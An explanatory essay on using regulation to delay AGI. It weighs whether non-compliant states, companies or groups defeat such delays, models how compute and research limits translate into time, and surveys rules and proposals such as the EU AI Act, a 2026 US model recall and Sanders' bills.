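# Using regulation to delay AGI, and the problem of developers who do not comply

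## What delaying AGI by regulation means, and who might not comply

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Several companies are trying to build it, and governments could slow them down by restricting the advanced chips, large training runs, research and money they depend on. People who want governments to do this mostly fear that developers will build systems nobody can control. The fear is common among researchers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI outperforms people at every task.

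A restriction delays only the developers who comply or can be forced to. A hostile state, a secret government programme or a determined group might keep going, and if one of them reached AGI, everyone else would have gained nothing by holding back, or less than they had hoped.

### Terms and measures

Superintelligence (ASI) is AI substantially better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A law could in principle allow AGI and forbid superintelligence, but the two may be close together. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) mainly want to prevent superintelligence. They would still halt progress before anyone has AGI that can do AI research, because such a system might produce a superhuman successor within months or a few years.

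Developers make a modern AI model by running an automated process on many chips at once. The process adjusts the model's weights, the hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it behaves, to improve its output. One complete run of this process is called a training run. Compute is the computing power used to train, test and run models, and analysts measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

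Chips vary in speed, so analysts convert mixed stocks into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same capacity. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second in a number format common in training. At 40% of that speed, a thousand H100s would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025.

Some developers keep their weights secret and sell access to the model. Others release the weights openly, so anyone with enough hardware can download, run and modify the model, and no government can recall it.

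Lawmakers would struggle to define "AGI" in a statute. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), Sotala and Yampolskiy report the objection that no clear line separates AGI from narrower AI and that attempts to draw one have failed. Many proposals regulate compute instead, partly because it can be measured. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, defended total training computation as a good proxy for a system's power in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). However, the relationship between compute and power changes over time. Algorithmic progress gives the same capability for less compute, so a training run of any fixed size produces a more powerful system each year.

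### How near AGI is

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tracks progress by the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. The tasks are mostly in software, and their length has grown steeply. Forecasting a date for AGI from this trend takes judgement, and forecasts differ a lot. In 2015 Sotala and Yampolskiy reported that many writers expected AGI in twenty to one hundred years. More recent forecasts are much nearer. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for AI that automates AI research, the threshold their plan is meant to prevent AI from reaching, run from 2028 to 2033. A rule that takes three years to negotiate would come too late if the earliest date is right, but the latest would leave time to build an inspectorate. The frontier, meaning the most capable systems and their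 developers, is small for now. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models, and the best open-weight models come from Chinese developers some months behind.

### Slowing, pausing and preventing

"Delay" can refer to three different aims, and an objection that defeats one may not defeat another. Slowing means work continues more slowly, for example because chips are scarcer or approvals take longer. Pausing means developers stop at some line, such as a given size of training run, for a fixed term or until certain conditions hold. Prevention means nobody ever builds AGI.

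Suppose that AGI would arrive in three years without regulation, but that under a strict regime one developer cheats and builds it in eight. The regime delayed AGI by five years but failed as a permanent ban. Whether it worked as a pause depends on what people wanted the pause for. Five years would be enough if safety researchers needed four extra years, but not if they needed ten.

Writers do not always distinguish these aims. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) uses "slowing" to cover slower progress overall, shifting effort away from riskier work, and halting whole categories of research until people are strongly confident that they are safe. The last of these is a pause, which Grace says could become permanent for systems that turn out to be intrinsically unsafe.

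### How the idea developed

Sotala and Yampolskiy trace the wish to stop the machines to the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler, who wanted "war to the death" proclaimed on them at once. People began to ask who would have to cooperate much later.

In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted strategies for dealing with dangerous technologies by the cooperation they require. A unanimous strategy fails catastrophically if even one person or small group defects. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of some large body, such as a legislature or the United Nations, to act as required. A local strategy needs only enough talent and money in one place to get a specific task done. Yudkowsky classed slowing a dangerous technology as majoritarian and difficult. He thought halting it tends to require unanimity, which he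 considered impossible to get. He preferred a local strategy in which somebody builds a safe AI before anyone builds an unsafe one, and he thought raising $100 million for that would be vastly easier than pushing through a global political change.

Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey already contains much of today's debate. They describe proposals for boards that would vet AGI research, and for a treaty under which states would restrict or temporarily prohibit research once a body of experts found a reasonable level of concern. They also discuss controlling hardware. Berglas wanted to outlaw more powerful processors but later abandoned the idea as unworkable, while Branwen pointed out that chip factories are few, expensive and hard to hide. Sotala and Yampolskiy worry that a single uncooperative nation might be enough for catastrophe, and that limits in some countries could give others a reason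 to speed up. They still favour regulation, though they are not sure which kind, because an arms race seems to them one of the worst possible outcomes. They reject permanent relinquishment because they know of no case in which people have permanently given up a technology as general and useful as AGI.

Part of that survey is now out of date. Sotala and Yampolskiy repeated the claim that AGI would need far less infrastructure than nuclear weapons and be much harder to detect, although they also noted that cutting-edge research tends to require investments large enough to notice. Scher and colleagues now base their whole scheme on the observation that frontier development requires thousands of expensive, specialised chips.

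In Grace's experience, people who worried about extinction from AI had mostly dismissed actively slowing it by 2022. Grace found it odd that they were willing to try designing a safe machine of godlike power, yet considered it hopelessly ambitious to persuade other people to hold off on building one. Grace argued that stigma, good information about the danger, and similar laws that different countries adopt for their own reasons can all help coordinate a slowdown without a world treaty.

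Three months later, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) took the argument to the public, calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable and cover all key actors, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange one quickly. More than 30,000 people signed within a year, according to Aguirre's *The Pause Letter* (2024). No leading developer adopted the pause. Fortune (2023) pointed out at the time that the letter did not explain how the pause would be verified.

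The institute responded to the worry about other countries in its FAQs by saying that six months is not long enough for them to catch up. But it conceded in the same document that the governance measures it hoped for would take longer than that. Its response therefore applies only to a pause too short to put those measures in place, and a longer pause would need another way to keep other countries from catching up.

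The Future of Life Institute's next appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, had no fixed term. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry were among those who called for the ban in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Tens of thousands of people signed the statement in late 2025. The prohibition covers only superintelligence, so a signatory could consistently welcome AGI, and the statement does not specify who would enforce it.

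Scher and colleagues fill that gap with a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt the advance towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. They write that the halt "must extend to all countries". The plan comes from the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded and resembles the unanimous strategy he had written off in 2008, except that it does not depend on every state agreeing. It relies on a coalition strong enough to bring reluctant states in, or to suppress their AI work if they stay out, which makes it a majoritarian strategy backed by force.

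### The claim that one developer is enough

In its strongest form, the argument against delaying AGI by regulation is that rules slow the developers who obey them, who are likely to be the more careful ones. If a single capable developer carries on, AGI still arrives, built by someone willing to ignore or break safety rules. A law meant to reduce the danger would then have left AGI to the developers least suited to build it.

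The argument needs several premises, and people who find it obvious tend to assume them all at once.

1. Some developer outside the rules wants AGI enough to pay for it and to risk punishment. Beliefs about danger matter here. Grace points out that for anyone who thinks AGI means near-certain death, a rival's project is no reason to start one.
2. That developer can get the chips, people and methods without help from those who obey. Rules that shrink the world's supply of chips or of published research slow the violator too.
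3. Nobody discovers the project and stops it in time.
4. The project succeeds while the delay still matters. A covert effort that needs fifteen years does not spoil a ten-year pause.
5. One AGI is enough to do irreparable harm, whatever everyone else has. Without this premise the argument still shows that AGI arrives, but not that its arrival defeats the purpose of the rule.

Yudkowsky put most weight on the power of a single AGI. In his 2008 chapter, he argued that a majoritarian strategy works only if a lone defector cannot cause a global catastrophe, which depends on the technology and not on what a legislature decides. He also saw that the odds build up over repeated chances. If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of reaching AGI in secret over some period, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. That figure depends heavily on the assumption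 of independence. If all ten need chips from the same few factories, one effective control lowers all ten chances together.

Even if every premise is true, regulation could still achieve something. Grace writes that people who think about AI risk tend to treat a rule as worthless if it will not stop every dangerous project, and calls this a mistake because quantities in the real world are finite. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might buy around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause without global enforcement might buy perhaps a couple of years. These are rough guesses from advocates of a global halt, who have a reason to find partial pauses inadequate. Still, it is more useful to debate how much time an incomplete rule would gain than whether every developer would comply.

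### Who might carry on

A non-compliant actor is any state, company, group or person that does restricted AI work, whether or not the rules legally bind it. *Plan B for Strong AI* (Bess, 2020) gives a chapter to the hard cases under the heading "rogues, cheaters, fanatics". This list is a fair start, but it seems to leave out the respectable firm that moves abroad.

States that do not sign an agreement to delay AGI break no promise by developing it. A government might stay out because it doubts the danger, or because it wants the military and economic lead that AGI could bring. It can fund the project from its national budget and power it from its national grid, and its police will protect the work rather than shut it down.

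States that sign a treaty and then cheat can draw on the same kinds of resources but have more to hide. They may cheat out of fear as much as ambition. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the economist James Miller's argument that, if secret AGI work is easy, most nations could end up violating a treaty even though keeping it would be in all their interests. A state that cheats has to get past inspectors, but it may also have lawful data centres where it can hide unlawful work.

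Companies that evade the rules or relocate want to make a profit or avoid being beaten by competitors. Scher and colleagues note that Elon Musk has indicated he takes part in the race because he believes it would happen without him. Frontier companies have more of the relevant expertise than anyone else. But their staff and data centres are within some government's reach, and a company that wants to escape one government generally needs another to take it in.

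Small groups and lone researchers may act from conviction, curiosity or malice. They have little money and few chips, so they depend on what others have published, above all on open weights. They differ from the "rogue actors" that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) worry about in *Superintelligence Strategy*, who would use AI that is good at hacking or virology to cause a catastrophe. A rogue actor could do that with a model that another developer had trained, without coming close to building AGI.

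## How limits on computing power and research turn into time

Analysts often combine training compute and algorithmic progress into one quantity, effective compute, which is the physical compute used in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the software. "Software" here includes training data as well as algorithms. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, gives a hypothetical example in which one FLOP with 2025 software achieves as much as ten with 2020 software. A rule delays AGI by slowing the growth of physical compute, software efficiency, or both.

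### What governments can restrict, and how soon it bites

Chips are the easiest input to control. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* points out that only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design AI chips, and only a few, such as TSMC, Intel and SMIC, can produce them. But a ban on new chips would not slow developers immediately, because they would still have their old ones. The largest known AI data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At 40% of full speed, it could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP a month, roughly 400 times what it took to train DeepSeek-R1. Developers with that much hardware could make their training runs larger for a while by using more of their existing chips for a single run or by training for longer.

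A ban on new data centres would also be slow to limit computing power. Gigawatt-scale sites take about two years to build, so if the ban exempted those already under construction, capacity would keep growing until they were finished. A compute cap is a legal limit on the size of a training run or on the number of chips anyone may hold outside supervision. It could stop the next large run on the day it came into force, at least among developers who obey it.

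Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI progress, estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. Multiplied together, these rates roughly match the 5-fold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch reports for frontier language models since 2020. If spending stopped rising and chips kept improving, training compute would grow about 1.5-fold a year. Governments could forbid investment in frontier training or make investors liable for it. Developers whose costs more than triple each year constantly need new funding, so a ban that frightened investors would probably hurt them by the next funding round.

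Data is harder to restrict. Developers used to train on uncurated web text, and now use heavily filtered and often machine-generated data chosen for particular tasks. They can also train a small model on the output of a larger one, which is called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities for 3% of its training compute. A government could ban distillation, regulate firms that sell training data, or have inspectors review what developers train on. But existing datasets are easy to copy and would remain in use. It helps regulators that distillation mostly reproduces what a larger model can already do. If nobody could train larger models, distillation would reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities without making the most capable models much better.

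Governments cannot recall a published algorithm, but they can restrict the search for new ones, which means restricting researchers. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) gives tens of thousands as a reasonable estimate of the number of people who matter to frontier development, within a range from thousands to tens of millions depending on who is included. A research ban could close the relevant teams at law-abiding companies within days, but progress would continue for some time as developers used ideas they had already found.

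### A simple growth model

Because effective compute is a product, the growth rates of its two factors add when written as logarithms. Suppose that training compute grows c-fold a year and software efficiency grows a-fold. A rule then cuts compute growth to c′-fold and slows software progress to a fraction s of its old rate. The pace that remains, as a share of the old one, is

(ln c′ + s × ln a) / (ln c + ln a)

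For example, if compute grows 4-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold, effective compute grows 12-fold a year, about the rate used in *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*. Freezing compute reduces its yearly growth factor, c′, to 1. Since the logarithm of 1 is zero, only the software term remains. Progress slows to ln 3 / ln 12, or about 44%, of its original pace, so progress that would have taken three years takes about 6.8.

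If research effort also fell to 10% of its earlier level, progress would probably fall by less, because large research communities duplicate work and pursue weaker ideas. If the pace of software progress follows the square root of effort, a tenth of the effort gives about 32% of the progress. The overall pace would then drop to 14%, and the three years would become about 21.

Cutting research effort to 10% while compute kept growing would extend the three years to only 4.3. The compute freeze alone adds 3.8 years and the research cut alone adds 1.3, but both together add more than 18. Progress in one area can make up for restrictions on another, which is why Scher thinks a durable halt has to cover compute, algorithms and data.

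These are illustrations, not forecasts, and the results depend heavily on the inputs, of which the growth of software efficiency is especially uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives three estimates of around 3- to 4-fold a year. Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess of 10-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold, and describes the evidence as "pretty shoddy". MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets a still higher figure by measuring how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls, but matching an existing capability may be easier than reaching a new one.

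The table uses Epoch AI's figure of 5-fold yearly growth in training compute and shows how long three years of progress would take under each assumption about software.

| Software growth before the rule | Compute frozen | Compute frozen and research effort at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold a year | 10 years | 32 years |
| 3-fold a year | 7.4 years | 23 years |
| 10-fold a year | 5.1 years | 16 years |
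| 50-fold a year | 4.2 years | 13 years |

A freeze on chips causes less delay when software improves faster. If governments held spending constant but let chips keep improving, the three years would lengthen to only about 4.3 years, using Epoch AI's central figures.

The assumed returns to research effort matter even more. In the 4-fold and 3-fold example, the 21 years would be about 15 if progress followed the cube root of effort and 68 if it were directly proportional to effort. The square root is a guess, because nobody has measured what happens when a government suddenly outlaws nine tenths of a research field.

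### When better algorithms need more compute

The model treats compute and software as independent, but they may not be. Earlier work estimated that training efficiency improved by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the source of this gain. They took a small transformer, the design behind today's language models, removed improvements one at a time, and measured how much extra compute the transformer needed to perform as well. At small scale, the changes they tested together gave less than a tenfold gain.

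Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers of different sizes alongside LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, this trend gives early transformers a 352-fold advantage over LSTMs. A better balance between model size and quantity of data adds a further 3.7-fold gain. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the gains that the researchers could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale.

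If that is right, much of what analysts measured as steady invention came from a few inventions whose benefits grew as developers used more compute. A freeze on compute would end that part of software progress too. It would also make new methods harder to find, because some of the best ones look ordinary in small tests. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may slow algorithmic progress substantially.

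The study's largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, though, and the extrapolation spans about five orders of magnitude in compute. The study stops in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length, and it included no experiments on data. According to Epoch AI's essay, better data probably accounts for most software progress. That would help explain why capabilities kept improving during a year when training compute grew little. It would also weaken the case that a cap on compute holds back software too.

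Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, build the dependence into a model. They assume that the bottleneck in finding algorithms is the compute for experiments, and that researchers are not the constraint. If A is algorithmic efficiency and E is experimental compute, then

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where β is positive, so each further gain is harder to find, and λ sets how much experiments help. In the long run, algorithmic efficiency grows at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. Halving the growth of all research compute therefore halves the growth of AI capabilities as well. With experimental compute completely frozen, progress in this model never settles at 44% or any other fixed pace. It keeps slowing down, because ideas get harder to find and nothing grows to compensate.

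Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. The model then projects that AI will succeed half the time at month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. These dates are doubtful because they are based on task length doubling every seven months, and METR reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months in November 2026. The four-year gap still gives a sense of how much a slowdown in compute growth could matter if the model is right. Whitfill and colleagues' experiment on two families of open models tested how training compute translates into task length, but not whether algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute, the assumption that matters most for a freeze.

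*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another reading of the results on scale, in which researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because developers were scaling up. Under a cap, they would have good reason to look for methods that perform well at smaller scales. Finding such methods often takes little hardware. Scher cites an analysis by Barnett which found that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop around half of the algorithmic innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.

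DeepSeek-V3 shows what a developer can do with restricted hardware. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* reports that the model's final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours, equivalent to 2,000 chips running for about two months. But at the time, other companies were still scaling up and showing what was possible, and developers under a global cap would not have that help.

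In the 4-fold and 3-fold example, a freeze on compute would probably slow progress to less than 44% of its old pace, at least at first. How much less is unknown, and researchers could regain some of the lost speed as they adapted to the cap.

### AI that does the research

The model also leaves out AI's contribution to research. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. Suppose again that human effort falls to 10%, but AI makes each remaining researcher ten times as productive. Total effort then returns to its original level, and the 21 years fall to 6.8. The threat of prison does not deter AI systems, and anyone who has a system's weights can run as many copies as their chips allow.

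Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* describes a more extreme possibility, in which AI that can do AI research finds software improvements, the improved AI finds more, and progress speeds up without any new hardware. This depends largely on the returns to research. If doubling the cumulative research effort more than doubles software efficiency, the process accelerates. Otherwise, it dies out.

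According to Epoch AI's essay, existing estimates fall on both sides of that line. Correcting them for faster software progress makes an explosion look more likely, but accounting for algorithms that need a lot of compute makes it look less likely. The essay leans against an explosion but does not rule it out. If one did begin, a freeze on chips might gain very little time, which is a strong reason to impose restrictions before AI can do the research by itself, as Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would.

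### How a ban works without catching everyone

A ban on AI research could greatly reduce research effort even if investigators missed many violations. Most AI researchers want to publish, be paid well and do work that other people respect, and companies need investors and customers. Once the research is a crime, even those who are confident of never being caught lose most of these things. Scher argues that criminal penalties, social stigma and the withdrawal of investment would all reduce the number of people willing to take part.

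In June 2026, Scher estimated that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to roughly 1–10% of its earlier level under such an agreement. Scher calls the estimate informal and speculative, says it is sensitive to how credible enforcement is, and gives no calculation for it. Even if the range is right, it is too wide to predict how long a ban would last. In the 4-fold and 3-fold illustration with square-root returns, three years of progress would take 21 years at 10% of the earlier effort and 68 years at 1%.

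The estimate also averages over very different people. Fear of prosecution should work well on companies and most academics, but it would do little to deter researchers in a secret state programme, whose government can promise them immunity, money and honour. The remaining 5% of effort might achieve almost nothing if it were scattered among hobbyists who could not safely share results, but it would be much more dangerous if it were concentrated in one well-equipped state laboratory.

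### Compute, algorithms or publication

People who want to slow AI down disagree about which input to limit. *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, describes a deal between the United States and China that postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Under its proposal, Plan A, compute keeps growing in data centres that both countries can inspect, while regulators hold back improvements in algorithms. The main reason is that a spy or a departing employee can take a new algorithm to a covert project, but cannot take a million chips. If progress comes mostly from adding compute, it stays in the data centres that inspectors can monitor.

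Companies would also have to publish their research, so they would gain less from discovering something first. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI praising this part of the plan. But Romeo Dean, one of the forecasters, has since accepted that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation, because openness would not be enough.

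Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that growing compute makes a breakdown of the deal more dangerous. Under the plan, the world's compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 could take about two weeks in 2033, and a day or less in 2040. The banned algorithms would also already be public, so anyone who broke the deal could use them immediately.

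Forethought leans towards starting the other way round, by banning new compute and letting software improve slowly. It concedes two large drawbacks. The first is that developers would have less compute for big models that reason in readable text, which are probably safer than smaller models whose reasoning nobody can follow. The second is that software would leak to covert projects, though governments could limit this by improving security and favouring algorithms that work only at large scale or run badly on other people's hardware. Forethought's best argument is that a government that starts with little compute can add more later, whereas one that has allowed a huge build-out would have to persuade its owners to destroy it.

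Other critics doubt that officials could control algorithms at all. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagined an Indian company releasing a model that seems slightly smarter than its published methods can explain. While an understaffed American agency investigates, rivals copy the technique, and by the time world leaders discuss it, everyone depends on it. The commenter doubted that such controls could slow progress more than twofold and would rather dismantle the chip supply chain, which might take 10–20 years to rebuild.

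A member of the project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better. The worry was that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips could be decisive in a world that had given up data centres, though it would matter little in a world full of them. The commenter answered that chips probably wear out after about five years, and that a secret AI would struggle to take over a world with few robots and computers for it to use.

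Another participant thought that heavy restrictions on the supply of compute could buy 15–30 years on their own in many scenarios, much more than the simple growth model allows. In the 4-fold and 3-fold example, a freeze on compute would add 15–30 years to a three-year wait only if it also cut algorithmic progress to between about a fifth and two fifths of its old rate. The claim therefore holds only if algorithmic progress depends on compute about as strongly as Gundlach and colleagues suggest.

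Some people want to restrict publication as well. One commenter feared that researchers would discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, whatever happened to the large data centres. The commenter wanted penalties for spreading new AI methods and, ideally, bans on founding or funding laboratories and on training researchers. As an example, they cited the paper that introduced the transformer. Google published it, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their success on it.

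The project replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, and that secrecy would not remove the danger from governments. If American and Chinese officials both knew of a very efficient algorithm, either government could run it in secret. The commenter conceded that foreign states might spend more on their own research if the United States kept its methods from them. A reply to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* argued that sudden breakthroughs that work with far less than frontier levels of compute have been rare.

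The effect of publishing research depends on what remains to be discovered. If most future advances need enormous training runs, publishing them mainly helps developers whom inspectors can already watch. If a much more efficient method exists and a small team can find it, a single paper describing it could make years of chip controls ineffective.

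## Rules in force and proposed, from release reviews to a global ban

No rule now in force in the United States or the European Union limits how much compute a developer may use or which algorithms it may research. Existing rules mostly concern what a company does when it brings a model to market. Proposals in Congress go much further, and some proposed agreements between countries would halt AI progress for decades.

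### Reporting duties and early access

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and covers any company that offers general-purpose models in the EU, wherever the company is based. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The company must then notify the European Commission, test the model for dangers, reduce the ones it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. These duties took effect in August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market.

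The Act does not make a company wait for permission to release a model. A company can do much of the required testing and paperwork while the model is still in training, so the delay is probably small. The company can also release its model elsewhere first. The Act exempts military and national security uses, as well as research and development before a model reaches the market, so it would barely affect a secret state project.

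In the United States, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, after Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorize mandatory licences for developing or releasing models. Even if every developer took part and waited the full period, releases would be delayed by only about a month, and training would continue.

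### The forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models

Ten days later, the administration took two models off the market without any licensing law. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the letter put the company's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, under export controls covering every location outside the United States and foreign nationals inside it. Anthropic cut off access to both models for all its customers, presumably because it had no quick way to tell which of them were American.

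The Harvard Law Review identifies the letter as an "is informed" letter, which imposes an export licence requirement on a company immediately, without a draft rule or a period for public comment. The Commerce Department had sent such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Lawfare describes this as the first time anyone had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. The law is unsettled on whether a company exports anything when a person abroad types in a prompt and the model replies, so the government might lose if a company challenged the next such letter in court.

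Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Anthropic said the government believed it had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, or bypass its safeguards. The company replied that models already on the market carried the same risks, and that one narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users.

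Two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, Tech Policy Press reported in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Both models returned on July 1, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*, so the withdrawal lasted 19 days. The White House called the bans "a last resort", CEPA reports.

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 openly on June 26. At the government's request, it first released the model only to a small group of partners, and the administration approved a broad launch on July 8, as the Center for American Progress recounts in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In a statement quoted in RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default".

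Several analysts concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice, despite the executive order's disclaimer. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had predicted this when Trump signed the order. Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, and Conner pointed out in October that outsiders still did not know which models it covered. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's. It wants Congress to put into law a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and access to the courts.

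The American measures delayed releases by days or weeks, but there is little sign that they slowed development. A company that withdraws a model from its customers can still use it to build the next one, and can give its researchers the chips that served those customers. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026).

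The June letter may have accidentally hindered research. It seems to have barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from Mythos 5, since Lutnick had to exempt them two weeks later. If a government kept such a restriction in place for a year, a company with many foreign researchers would probably lose far more time than it would to a 30-day review.

The letter worked because Anthropic is an American company and had kept its weights secret. Foreign developers can carry on as before, and RANE warns that limits on American releases could help Chinese companies develop and sell competing models.

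### Bills in the US Congress

Senator Josh Hawley's S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), is the mildest of the bills. It would set up a federal programme to test advanced AI systems and give Congress evidence for later rules, and any delay would come from the testing. According to Congress Docket, a site that summarises bills, a system counts as advanced if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations.

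In March 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres. The bill covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, as well as sites that draw more than 20 megawatts and have the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. Work on unfinished sites would also have to stop, so the moratorium would take effect sooner than a ban that exempted them.

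The moratorium would end only when Congress had passed laws that met a long list of conditions and had expressly lifted it. One condition is federal approval of AI products before release. Others have little to do with AI safety. The laws would have to prevent job losses from AI, share the industry's wealth with the public, and stop new data centres from raising electricity bills, harming the climate or being built without local consent. Congress could take many years to agree on such laws. But it could also repeal the moratorium at any time with an ordinary law, so the delay might be very long or quite short.

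Existing data centres would keep running, and the bill puts no limit on training runs, so companies could shift chips from serving customers to training. To discourage companies from building abroad, the bill would forbid exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. The export ban would be only as effective as American control over the chip trade, and it would not affect chips that other countries make for themselves.

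The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders introduced in September 2026 with Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, would restrict the AI systems themselves through a permanent ban and a temporary pause. The ban would cover any system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, as Stan reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026).

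An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, used a wider definition that included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, so it would have banned AGI as well. The difference could soon matter. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day the two men announced the bill, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI.

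The pause would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. It would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. The bill sets no date for this, so a president could end the pause early by rushing to set up the department with weak rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty for years. Stan explains that after the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to develop or sell advanced AI. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they would have to submit their plans before development and get approval before public deployment.

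People who break the bill's rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty." *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, compares the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

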